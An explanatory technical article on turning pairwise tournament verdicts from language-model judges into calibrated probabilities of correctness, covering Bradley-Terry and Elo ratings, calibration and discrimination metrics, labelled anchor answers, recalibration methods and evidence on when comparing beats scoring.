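# Getting calibrated confidence from language model judges through pairwise tournaments

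## What a judge's confidence is, and how a tournament could measure it

A pairwise tournament estimates how much confidence each answer in a set deserves. A language model acts as the judge, comparing two answers at a time and picking the one more likely to be correct. A rating system like those used in chess then turns the results into one number per answer. The more common method is to ask the judge directly for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that an answer is correct. Researchers have tried tournaments because models often give probabilities that are too high when asked this way, and because choosing between two answers may be easier than grading one alone.

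A judge is a language model asked to evaluate outputs, either its own or another model's. Its confidence is a number attached to a verdict, and the term implies nothing about what the model feels. Developers often use judges to evaluate more outputs than people could check by hand. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a judge model reviewed about 4,100 test sessions per model and scored each on several dozen dimensions of behaviour. Judges also supply the reward signal in some training runs. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), anyone who relies on judges without a usable confidence must either trust every verdict or review every verdict, which defeats the purpose of automating.

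When a judge's confidence is usable, we can accept some of its decisions and check the others. In one version, described in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an inexpensive judge's confident decisions stand and its uncertain ones go to a stronger judge. Accuracy doesn't measure how useful a judge's confidence is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one of them gives its errors low confidence, a user can find that model's errors but can't tell the other's from its correct answers. The paper also reviews the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration figures in any of them.

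### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A judge's confidence can mean the probability that an item is correct or the probability that item A is better than item B, and the two can differ widely. If one failed proof has a single slip near the end and another is nonsense from the first line, the probability that the first is better may be 99%, while the probability that it is correct is close to zero. With two flawless proofs, each is almost certainly correct, but the probability that the first is better than the second is about 50%.

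*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures comparative confidence. For each of 490 pairs of answers, a judge gave a probability that A was better than B, and the paper compared these probabilities with how often A won. When the judge gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 0.69, but A won 46% of the time. Even if the two figures had matched, they would not have shown whether any of the answers was right.

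A single model can also give consistent verdicts when comparing two responses that it scores almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks, each with a pair of good responses, and had them compare every pair 50 times and score every response 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average gap in scores within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on 8 of the 29 tasks for one judge, and 10 for the other, all 50 comparisons gave the same verdict. Yagubyan interprets this to mean that a forced choice can amplify a difference that is weak or absent. The ten-point scale may also be too coarse to register a real difference, since nearly every response got a 9. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it measured consistency, not correctness.

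The probability that answer A is better than answer B equals the probability that A is correct if exactly one of the two is correct, and the judge knows this and chooses on correctness alone. Some test sets for judges consist of such pairs. An overseer with a single answer to assess has no such guarantee and needs the probability that the answer is correct. That probability is the main subject here, and comparisons matter as a possible way to estimate it.

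### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% should be correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the exact probabilities. A judge can have either property without the other. If 50 out of 100 answers are correct and a judge gives every answer 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) use this case in *Language Models Prefer What They Know* to explain why they do not rely on a calibration measure alone.

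Four measures recur in the experiments.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration only. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Its value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better, and it reflects both properties.
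- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination only. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence, and AUROC is the share of bets won. A coin flip scores 0.5.
- Selective-classification AUC also measures discrimination, mixed with plain accuracy. It takes the accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20% and so on up to all of them, and averages over every such cut-off.

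Applied to three imaginary judges of the same 100 answers, half of them correct, they give the following.

| What the judge outputs | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% for each correct answer, 85% for each incorrect one | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 correct), 10% for the other 50 (5 correct) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

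The judge in the middle row ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but it has the worst Brier score because it gives 85% to wrong answers. Anyone who knows whether some of the answers are correct can fix this by reading 95% as "correct" and 85% as "incorrect". Relabelling can't fix the judge in the top row, because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same number. The selective AUC of 0.85 is the highest possible when half the answers are wrong, so selective AUCs are comparable only between methods tested on the same answers.

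Results close to the top row occur in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared the confidence the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, verbal confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068). But it had half the resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). This was because verbal confidence, once calibrated, stayed near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge's confidence will be useful.

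A tournament's ranking is enough to compute AUROC and selective AUC, which depend only on the order of the answers, but ECE and the Brier score require probabilities.

### Asking for a number or asking for a winner

Direct elicitation means asking the judge for a probability or confidence score for one item at a time. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues use, the model answers a question and rates its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1. Direct elicitation is a special case of pointwise scoring, which covers any grade for a single item, including pass or fail. It takes one call per item, and the reply is already on the scale an overseer wants. Its known weaknesses are overconfidence and coarse scores. In earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to half of all examples across twelve datasets, so its scores can't rank those examples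 against each other.

(Confidence can also come from elsewhere, for instance from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, or from how often repeated samples agree. These are rivals to both methods and serve as baselines in several experiments.)

A tournament replaces the number with a series of choices between items, which can be answers to the same question or to different ones. Shrivastava and colleagues compare answers to different questions. They show a model two questions with its own answers and ask which it is more confident it answered correctly, then repeat this with other randomly chosen opponents, up to 15 per question. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) turn ordinary yes-or-no tasks into comparisons. For example, they ask which of two sentences is more acceptable instead of whether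 one sentence is grammatical. After some rounds, they can rank all the sentences by rating and draw the line between yes and no wherever the application needs it.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess how relevant search results were to a query. Relative judgments separated even close candidates, but their scores could not be compared across queries. Absolute grades could be compared across queries but left many results tied.

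### From verdicts to ratings

The standard way to combine the verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a rating r_i and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Equal ratings give each item a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-rated item a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Some texts, such as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), write the same model with a positive strength w_i for each item i, so that i beats j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). The rating is the logarithm of the strength. Adding 10 to every rating doesn't change the predictions, so only the differences between ratings matter.

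Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With two items, if A beats B in 8 comparisons out of 10, the best-fitting difference in ratings is the natural logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39, which the formula converts back to 80%. With many items, a computer adjusts all the ratings together. An item that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher one always fits a little better. Shrivastava and colleagues penalize large ratings to limit the effect of noisy verdicts, and this penalty also keeps the item's rating finite.

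Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve on a different scale and change after each game. The expected result for A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and the new rating is R_A + K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Yoon and colleagues use K = 32, a conventional chess value. Say answer A has a rating of 1000 and answer B has 1100. The expected result for A is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If the judge prefers A, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20.5 points, to 1020.5, and B falls by the same amount to 1079.5. Had the judge preferred B, as the ratings predicted, only 11.5 points would have changed hands. Surprising results move ratings more than expected ones do. Elo ratings also depend on the order in which the results arrive, which makes little sense for a fixed pile of answers,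 and Shrivastava and colleagues go through their comparisons several times so that the ratings settle. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once and has no such dependence.

Both formulas predict who wins a comparison. Neither contains any information about how many of the items are correct.

### Who meets whom

Comparing everything with everything soon becomes expensive, and the usual formats differ mainly in which comparisons they leave out.

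- In a round robin every item meets every other. For 100 items that is 4,950 comparisons.
- Random pairing draws opponents by lot, for as many rounds as the budget allows.
- The Swiss system pairs items with similar records in each round and eliminates nobody. Seven rounds with 100 items take 350 comparisons.
- In a knockout the loser drops out, so 99 comparisons are enough to find a winner among 100.

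A knockout tournament is a poor fit for measuring confidence. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) finds that its ranking is reliable only for first place, and an overseer wants to know about all the items, especially the doubtful ones. The Swiss system can also get the middle of the ranking wrong. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) cites a result that, with eight players, three rounds and no upsets, the system places only the first and last players correctly. Still, the Swiss system came closest to the true ranking when *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) simulated knockouts, group stages and Swiss tournaments under six assumptions about winning chances. The paper also found that comparing the same pair repeatedly was an inefficient use of matches.

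The players in those simulations have a true order of strength and some luck on the day. Language model judges have further defects. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt, such as coming first. Intransitivity means that preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of ratings can reproduce such a cycle. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the frequency of cycles to check how reliable a judge is.

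A tournament also uses many more calls than a single question about each item. Instead of making 15 comparisons per answer, one could ask the judge for the probability 15 times and take the average. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same amount of compute and the same set of answers already labeled correct or incorrect. Under those conditions, when are a tournament's probabilities of correctness more trustworthy than the ones the judge gives when asked?

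## Why a ranking is not yet a probability, and how labelled examples make it one

A tournament by itself produces only ratings, and many different sets of probabilities of correctness are consistent with the same ratings. To find out which set is right, someone has to label some of the answers as correct or incorrect.

### The missing constant

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so ratings of 2 and 1 fit the comparison results exactly as well as ratings of 102 and 101. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventions for choosing the zero point. Statisticians either make all the ratings add up to zero or give one chosen item a rating of zero. A rating of zero then means "average for this pool" or "as good as the chosen item", and in neither case can we tell from it whether an answer is correct.

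Suppose a judge runs a tournament on each of two pools of 100 answers. The first pool contains answers to easy questions, and 90 are correct. The second contains answers to hard questions, and only 30 are correct. If the answers differ by the same amounts within each pool, both tournaments produce the same wins and losses, and therefore the same 100 ratings. Even if the judge ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, the 50th-place answers have the same rating, but the one in the first pool is correct and the one in the second is not. More comparisons would measure the differences within each pool more precisely, but they wouldn't show how many answers are correct.

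Any method that uses only these results must return the same 100 probabilities for both pools. If those probabilities average 60%, they are 30 points too low for the first pool and 30 points too high for the second. Any other average is off by more than 30 points for one of the pools.

A gap in the ratings does not reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It would if the judge chose only on correctness, always preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one and having no preference among correct answers. The ratings in the first pool would then form a group of 90 above a group of 10, and those in the second a group of 30 above a group of 70, so the two pools would give different results. But in Yagubyan's experiment, judges preferred the same one of two good responses in 50 comparisons out of 50, so a clear gap could come from style. Even with a judge that chose only on correctness,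 if a pool contained only one group, its answers could all be correct or all be incorrect.

Researchers encountered the same problem in search engines before language model judges. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) points out that a common way of training search rankers depends only on the differences between documents' scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the training loss, so the scores can be very poor estimates of relevance even when the order is good.

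The scale of the ratings can be ambiguous too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models, which score responses during training, and gives each response an average quality and a spread around it. The paper proves that pairwise preferences determine neither the level of the averages nor the common scale of the averages and spreads. To fix this, it adds two yes-or-no labels to responses, one for whether the quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. Under the model's assumptions, the probabilities of passing the two thresholds determine the average and the spread.

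### Why rescaling the ratings doesn't help

Min-max normalization is an easy way to make ratings look like probabilities. It subtracts the lowest rating from each rating and divides by the range, so the worst item gets 0 and the best gets 1. Shrivastava and colleagues use it, although their main measure uses only the order of the answers.

The rescaled numbers don't work as probabilities. The best answer in a pool gets 100% even if every answer is wrong, and the worst gets 0% even if every answer is right. The numbers in between depend on the highest and lowest ratings in the pool. For example, ratings of −2, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If an answer rated −6 joins the pool, the same three ratings become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, although nobody has learned anything new about those three answers.

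Another way to set the missing level, without labels, is to ask the judge for the probability that each answer is correct, average these probabilities, and shift the ratings until they imply the same average. But this brings back the error that the tournament was supposed to avoid. If the judge's probabilities average 90% in a pool where 30% of the answers are correct, the shifted ratings will also imply an average of 90%.

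### Adding answers whose truth is known

The repair is to label some answers as correct or incorrect and enter them in the tournament as anchor items. It takes four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the pool and check each one, for example by running code against tests or asking an expert.
2. Run the tournament on all the answers together, without showing the judge the labels.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of being correct at each rating, using only the anchor items.
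4. Read the probabilities of the remaining answers off the curve.

The sample should be random because the curve describes only the kinds of problems in the sample. An overseer who uses textbook problems as anchors because their solutions are easy to look up may get a curve that is accurate for textbook problems but too optimistic for other problems.

Platt scaling, a method from 1999, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

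P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × r)))

Here r is the item's rating, a sets the overall level, and b sets how quickly the probability rises with the rating. Fitting means choosing the a and b that make the anchor items' labels most probable. The table shows two curves with b = 1.2.

| Rating | a = 0.4 | a = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | 6% |
| 0 | 60% | 18% |
| 1 | 83% | 43% |
| 2 | 94% | 71% |

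An answer with a rating of 1 is probably correct on the first curve and probably incorrect on the second. We can tell which curve applies only from the labels. Fitting a also compensates for the arbitrary constant in the ratings. If we add 10 to every rating, the fitted a falls by 12 and the probabilities stay the same.

The comparisons don't determine b either. A judge that reliably prefers longer answers will produce widely spread ratings, but if length is unrelated to correctness, b will be close to zero and every answer will get about the same probability. If the judge prefers wrong answers, b will be negative. Anchor items can therefore show that a tournament has measured something other than correctness.

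Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that the probability never falls as the rating rises, so its fitted curve is a staircase. Suppose six anchor items, from the lowest rating to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The method starts with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third value is higher than the fourth, so the method replaces both with their average and gets 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With so few labels the result is too extreme, since two correct answers at the top are not enough to justify 100%. With many labels, isotonic regression can fit shapes that Platt scaling can't. It uses only the order of the items, so it works even when the distances between ratings mean little.

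Some methods anchor ratings to opinions instead of facts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option", a standing alternative to the available responses. A positive score means that a response is more attractive than this option and therefore acceptable, and a negative score means that it isn't. This fixes the missing constant, but by the chooser's own standard of acceptability, so an overconfident judge will accept too many answers.

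Anchors change the values of ratings much more than their order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) computed ratings from experts' aesthetic judgments in four ways, two with anchors and two without, for 15 groups of items. All four gave nearly the same order. But in a test comparing the distributions of ratings, the two anchored methods matched in all 15 groups, while the anchored and unanchored versions of one Bradley-Terry method matched in only 5.

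### How many labels it takes

Estimating the overall level takes the fewest labels. With a random sample of 16 answers from each of the two pools above, we would expect about 14 correct answers from the first and about 5 from the second, which is enough to tell the pools apart. A more precise estimate takes more labels. If half the answers in a pool are correct, 16 labels estimate that share to within about 25 percentage points (a 95% margin), 100 labels to within 10 points, and 400 labels to within 5.

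Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, proved that a good ranking and a labelled sample are enough to get good probabilities. They measure ranking error as 1 minus AUROC. The "regret" of a ranking is its error minus the lowest error that any ranking could achieve on the same data. The regret of a set of probabilities is the average squared distance from the true probabilities, which is also how far their Brier score exceeds the best possible one. If p is the share of correct items, and we know the best non-decreasing curve from ranking scores to probabilities, then

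probability regret ≤ √(8 × p × (1 − p) × ranking regret)

The right-hand side goes to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible one, but the guarantee is loose for rankings that are merely good. With half the items correct, a ranking whose AUROC is 0.02 below the best possible could still lead to a Brier score 0.2 above the best possible. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

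In practice we have to estimate the curve from n labelled items, and Narasimhan and Agarwal use isotonic regression for this. Estimating the curve adds two terms to the bound, both of which shrink as n grows. The larger one is 96 × √(2 ln(n)/n). With 1,000 labels it is about 11, although a squared error between probabilities can never exceed 1. Getting this term below 0.1 would take roughly 32 million labels. The theorem shows that the conversion works with enough labels, but it doesn't help an overseer decide how many to collect.

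Their experiments are more informative about small samples. One dataset contained 4,601 emails, labelled as spam or not spam. Narasimhan and Agarwal trained a ranking model on a third of the emails, then discarded that third to imitate having a ranking without the data behind it. They used between 10% and 100% of the second third, so at least about 150 emails, to convert the ranking into probabilities, and tested the result on the last third. They compared this with an ordinary probability model trained from scratch on the same labels. Converting the ranking gave better probabilities when labels were scarce, but training from scratch was better when labels were plentiful, because errors in the original ranking limited how good the converted probabilities could be. A second dataset, of internet advertisements, showed the same pattern.

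The paper calls the relationship from rankings to probabilities "weak" because the conversion needs labelled data. It calls the reverse "strong" because good probabilities can serve directly as a ranking. Direct elicitation has an advantage when no labels are available, because its probabilities may be far off but are already estimates of the right quantity.

The theorem also assumes that an item's score doesn't depend on what else is in the sample, but a tournament rating depends on the item's opponents. The guarantee applies to tournament ratings only if new answers are rated on the same scale as the labelled ones, for instance by being compared with the same anchor items.

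### Probabilities from comparisons without labels

In one setting, comparisons can yield probabilities without any labels. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents a way to recover what an expert believes about an uncertain quantity, such as the combination of size, age and location of a house in California. The expert repeatedly sees two possible values and picks the more probable one. The goal is to estimate a belief density, a curve or surface that is high where the expert thinks the quantity is likely to be.

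The missing constant doesn't matter here because the probabilities of all the possible values must add up to 1. The same is true for a question with three possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Suppose the answers are rated 2, 1 and 0, and that the difference between two ratings is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other. The relative probabilities are then e², e and 1, or about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

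The probabilities of answers to different questions need not add up to a fixed total, because all of the answers could be correct, or none. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a tournament to rank statements by how probable they were, and noted that the resulting ratings could not be read directly as probabilities. They converted the ratings with the softmax function, which makes the results add up to 1 even though the statements were unrelated and their probabilities did not have to. With 100 statements, softmax gives an average probability of 1%, however many of them are true.

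Even if we know the total, we need to know how noisy the choices are. In the example with three answers, an answer rated 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time. A judge could produce that win rate by choosing in proportion to its beliefs, or by holding stronger beliefs and choosing more erratically. If the noise is twice as large as we assumed, the beliefs behind the same ratings are 87%, 12% and 2%. Mikkola and colleagues assume that the type and amount of noise are known. They also assume that the expert's preferences follow the logarithm of the belief density, and that the pairs come from a known distribution that covers everything the expert considers possible.

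Under these assumptions, the method starts from the values that won their comparisons. The winners cluster where the expert's belief is high, but they are more spread out than the belief itself, because an improbable value can still beat an even less probable one. The paper proves that, after a suitable change of coordinates, the two densities are related by

∇ log p(x) = τ(x) × ∇ log p_w(x)

Here p is the belief density, p_w is the density of the winners, and ∇ log gives the direction in which the logarithm of each density rises fastest, and how steeply. At every point x the two gradients point in the same direction, and the positive factor τ(x) corrects the steepness. The method learns p_w with a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, then estimates τ from the comparisons and applies the correction.

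The method recovered the two- and four-dimensional beliefs of simulated experts with less than half the error of an earlier method, on one of the paper's two measures. These experts satisfied the assumptions and made 1,000 comparisons per dimension. Mikkola and colleagues also tested the method on a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, using 220 comparisons of Californian houses described by eight features. The recovered beliefs resembled real housing data in several respects, such as the distribution of incomes. This result is weak evidence about judges, because the model's actual beliefs were unknown and it made fewer than 28 comparisons per feature. The researchers warn that results may be unreliable below about 100 comparisons per dimension without careful tuning.

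The method also recovers only the judge's beliefs, so even a perfect reconstruction will contain any mistake the judge is confident about. Calibration still requires a check against labelled examples.

### When the pool or the task changes

A curve fitted on one pool can give wrong probabilities on another. If each pool's average rating is set to zero, the same answer might be rated 1 among weak answers and −1 among strong ones. The curve with a = 0.4 would then give it an 83% chance of being correct in the first pool and 31% in the second. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate Bradley-Terry ratings for each evaluator and each set of contestants, and warns that ratings from different sets can't be subtracted directly. Entering the same anchor items in every pool and holding their ratings fixed puts the pools on one scale, provided the judge treats the anchors the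 same way each time.

Schmidt and colleagues found that a curve shared across tournaments can be well calibrated overall but inaccurate within individual tournaments. They had Bradley-Terry ratings of documents from a separate tournament for each search query, and wanted to predict whether the judge would say that a document met a given criterion. They fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of curve as Platt scaling, to the raw ratings from all the queries together, and compared it with a model from educational testing that also makes ratings comparable between queries. On 2,419 queries, both were well calibrated overall, and the logistic regression had an ECE of 0.012. Within individual queries, however, its average Brier score was 0.043, against 0.023 for the other model. Its errors on different queries went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall figure. The labels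 were the judge's own pass-or-fail answers, so the test did not measure whether either model's probabilities matched the truth.

Carrying recalibration over from one kind of task to another is a harder test. Afrin and Shihab (2026) examined how well this works in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, using direct scores instead of tournaments. Thirteen judges (twelve small open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5) saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and rated the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and summarization, with 40 questions in each. Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration curve on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 questions from another. They ran 1,176 such transfers, counting every judge, every ordered pair of domains and a repetition with answers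 from a second model.

They compared Platt scaling with temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, T. Temperature scaling converts a probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts back. With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. The table gives results for the main set of 448 transfers, which involved eight judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the raw scores.

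| Recalibration | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

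Platt scaling worked better with 16 labels from the target domain than with 24 from another domain. For temperature scaling, local labels had only a small advantage over labels from seven other domains, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Curves fitted on another domain did worse on judges with better raw scores. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain increased the Brier score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 local labels reduced the score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the curve from another domain increased the Brier score by 0.052, and the local curve reduced it by the same amount.

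The raw scores in the main set had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. The best method in the table lowers the average to about 0.24, so much of the benefit for the small judges may have come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle. The stronger judges ended up at about 0.18, clearly better than always answering 50%.

Afrin and Shihab found that similar accuracy in two domains is a poor guide to whether an overseer can reuse a curve from one in the other. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or assumptions about it. If the same score goes with a 25% chance of being correct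 in one possible world and a 75% chance in another, and the unlabelled data look identical in both, any single probability is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Ratings had the same problem in the two pools of 100 answers.

Showing that a borrowed calibration curve has failed takes many more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab designed a statistical test for this, but it caught only 13% of failed curves with 1,024 labels and none with 256 or fewer.

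No one has repeated this audit with tournament ratings. Ratings also depend on the pool, so there is little reason to expect their curves to transfer better. They may also need more labels than direct scores. Temperature scaling was the best choice with 16 labels, but it always leaves 50% at 50%, so it works only if the scores start at roughly the right level. Ratings are only relative to one another, so a tournament needs at least the two parameters of Platt scaling, which did slightly worse with the same 16 labels. The judges in the audit also had a reference answer, which an overseer checking new work would usually not have.

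### Recalibrating both methods

Labels improve direct scores as well as ratings, so part of any advantage a recalibrated tournament had over raw direct scores would come from the labels. A fair comparison fits the same kind of curve to each method's scores, using the same labelled answers, and tests both methods on answers not used for fitting.

After recalibration, the methods differ mainly in how well they order the answers. A calibration curve that always rises changes the probabilities but not their order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. (Isotonic regression can change AUROC a little, because its flat steps create ties.) If a judge gives half of the answers a score of 0.9 and 70% of those are correct, recalibration will change 0.9 to about 0.7, which matches the group's accuracy but leaves its answers tied. A tournament can help if its comparisons place the correct answers in that group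 above the incorrect ones more often than chance.

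## When comparing beats scoring: statistical theory and experiments with people

There is a simple argument that comparisons can never order a set of answers better than scores. A judge's scores for two answers already show which one the judge rated higher, and by how much. The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data cannot add information to it.

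The argument holds only for comparisons computed from scores. A judge who looks at both answers makes a new judgment, which may come from a different mental process with less noise. For example, a person can often see which of two suitcases is bigger without being able to estimate the volume of either.

### Seven tasks for people

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person to either score or compare items. Those scoring gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. Those comparing saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted each person's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items scored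 higher, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when converting scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
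| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The search results and taglines have no correct answers, so those two rows show how often people disagreed with each other. The times are for the whole task, not for one judgment.

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task, but the benefit varied a lot. For city distances, the converted scores were barely more accurate than chance, while for taglines the two methods were almost equal. Each conversion used two scores from the same person, so the extra errors can't come from some people scoring more generously than others. Ties may explain part of the gap, since someone who guesses 1,000 miles for two different distances hasn't indicated which is longer.

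A lower error rate per comparison doesn't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison gives only one bit of information, while a score also indicates how far apart two items are. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the items' values. They repeatedly drew five people from each version, fitted a statistical model to their answers, and rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons gave the more accurate order in all three tasks. The model pooled the raw scores of five people without correcting for how generously each person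 scored, which may explain some of the advantage of comparisons.

### Noise per judgment decides

The same paper proves that the choice between the two methods doesn't depend on how many judgments or items there are. Suppose there are d items and n judgments, spread evenly, with n large. If a single score has noise σ_c (its standard deviation around the true value), the best method of estimation has a worst-case squared error per item of

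d × σ_c² / n

For comparisons, the paper uses the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the true difference between two items, adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ_o, and declares whichever item comes out ahead the winner. The worst-case error per item then lies between

0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

where κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items spread out relative to the noise. Both methods' errors are proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of judgments halves both. What remains is the noise in a single judgment. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the same scaling holds for a wider family of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

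The theorem's constants are too loose to show which method is better in any realistic case. Even with κ at its maximum, the lower bound multiplies d × σ_o² / n by 0.0002 and the upper bound multiplies it by 80. The theorem therefore guarantees that comparisons are better only if a score has at least about nine times the noise of a comparison, and that scores are better only if a score has less than about one-seventieth of a comparison's noise.

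### A usable break-even point

An approximation gives a more practical threshold. Assume that the items are nearly equal in quality and that the Bradley-Terry model describes the comparisons.

1. A comparison that the first item wins with probability p carries p × (1 − p) units of statistical information about the difference in ratings. For nearly equal items p is about 1/2, so this is 1/4.
2. Each comparison involves two items, so n comparisons give each item 2n/d of them. The information about each item's rating is 2n/d × 1/4, or n/(2d).
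3. The variance of an estimate is roughly 1 divided by the information, so the variance of a rating is about 2d/n. (The opponents' ratings are uncertain too, but those errors largely cancel when an item has many opponents.)
4. With scores, each item gets n/d of them. If one score has noise s, measured in the same units as the ratings, the variance of the average is d × s² / n.

Comparisons are more precise than scores when s is above √2, or about 1.4, because 2d/n is then smaller than d × s² / n. With 100 items (d) and 1,000 judgments (n), comparisons give each rating a standard error of about 0.45. Scores give 0.32 if s is 1 and 0.63 if s is 2.

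Judges don't give scores in Bradley-Terry units, so s is hard to measure directly. An overseer can instead take pairs of nearly equal items whose true order is known and check how often each method gets the order right. If the noise in the scores is bell-shaped, the two methods break even when direct comparisons exceed 50% accuracy by about 1.25 times as much as converted scores do. For example, if converted scores put 58% of these pairs in the right order, direct comparisons must get more than 60% right to be the better method, because scores also carry information about the size of a difference.

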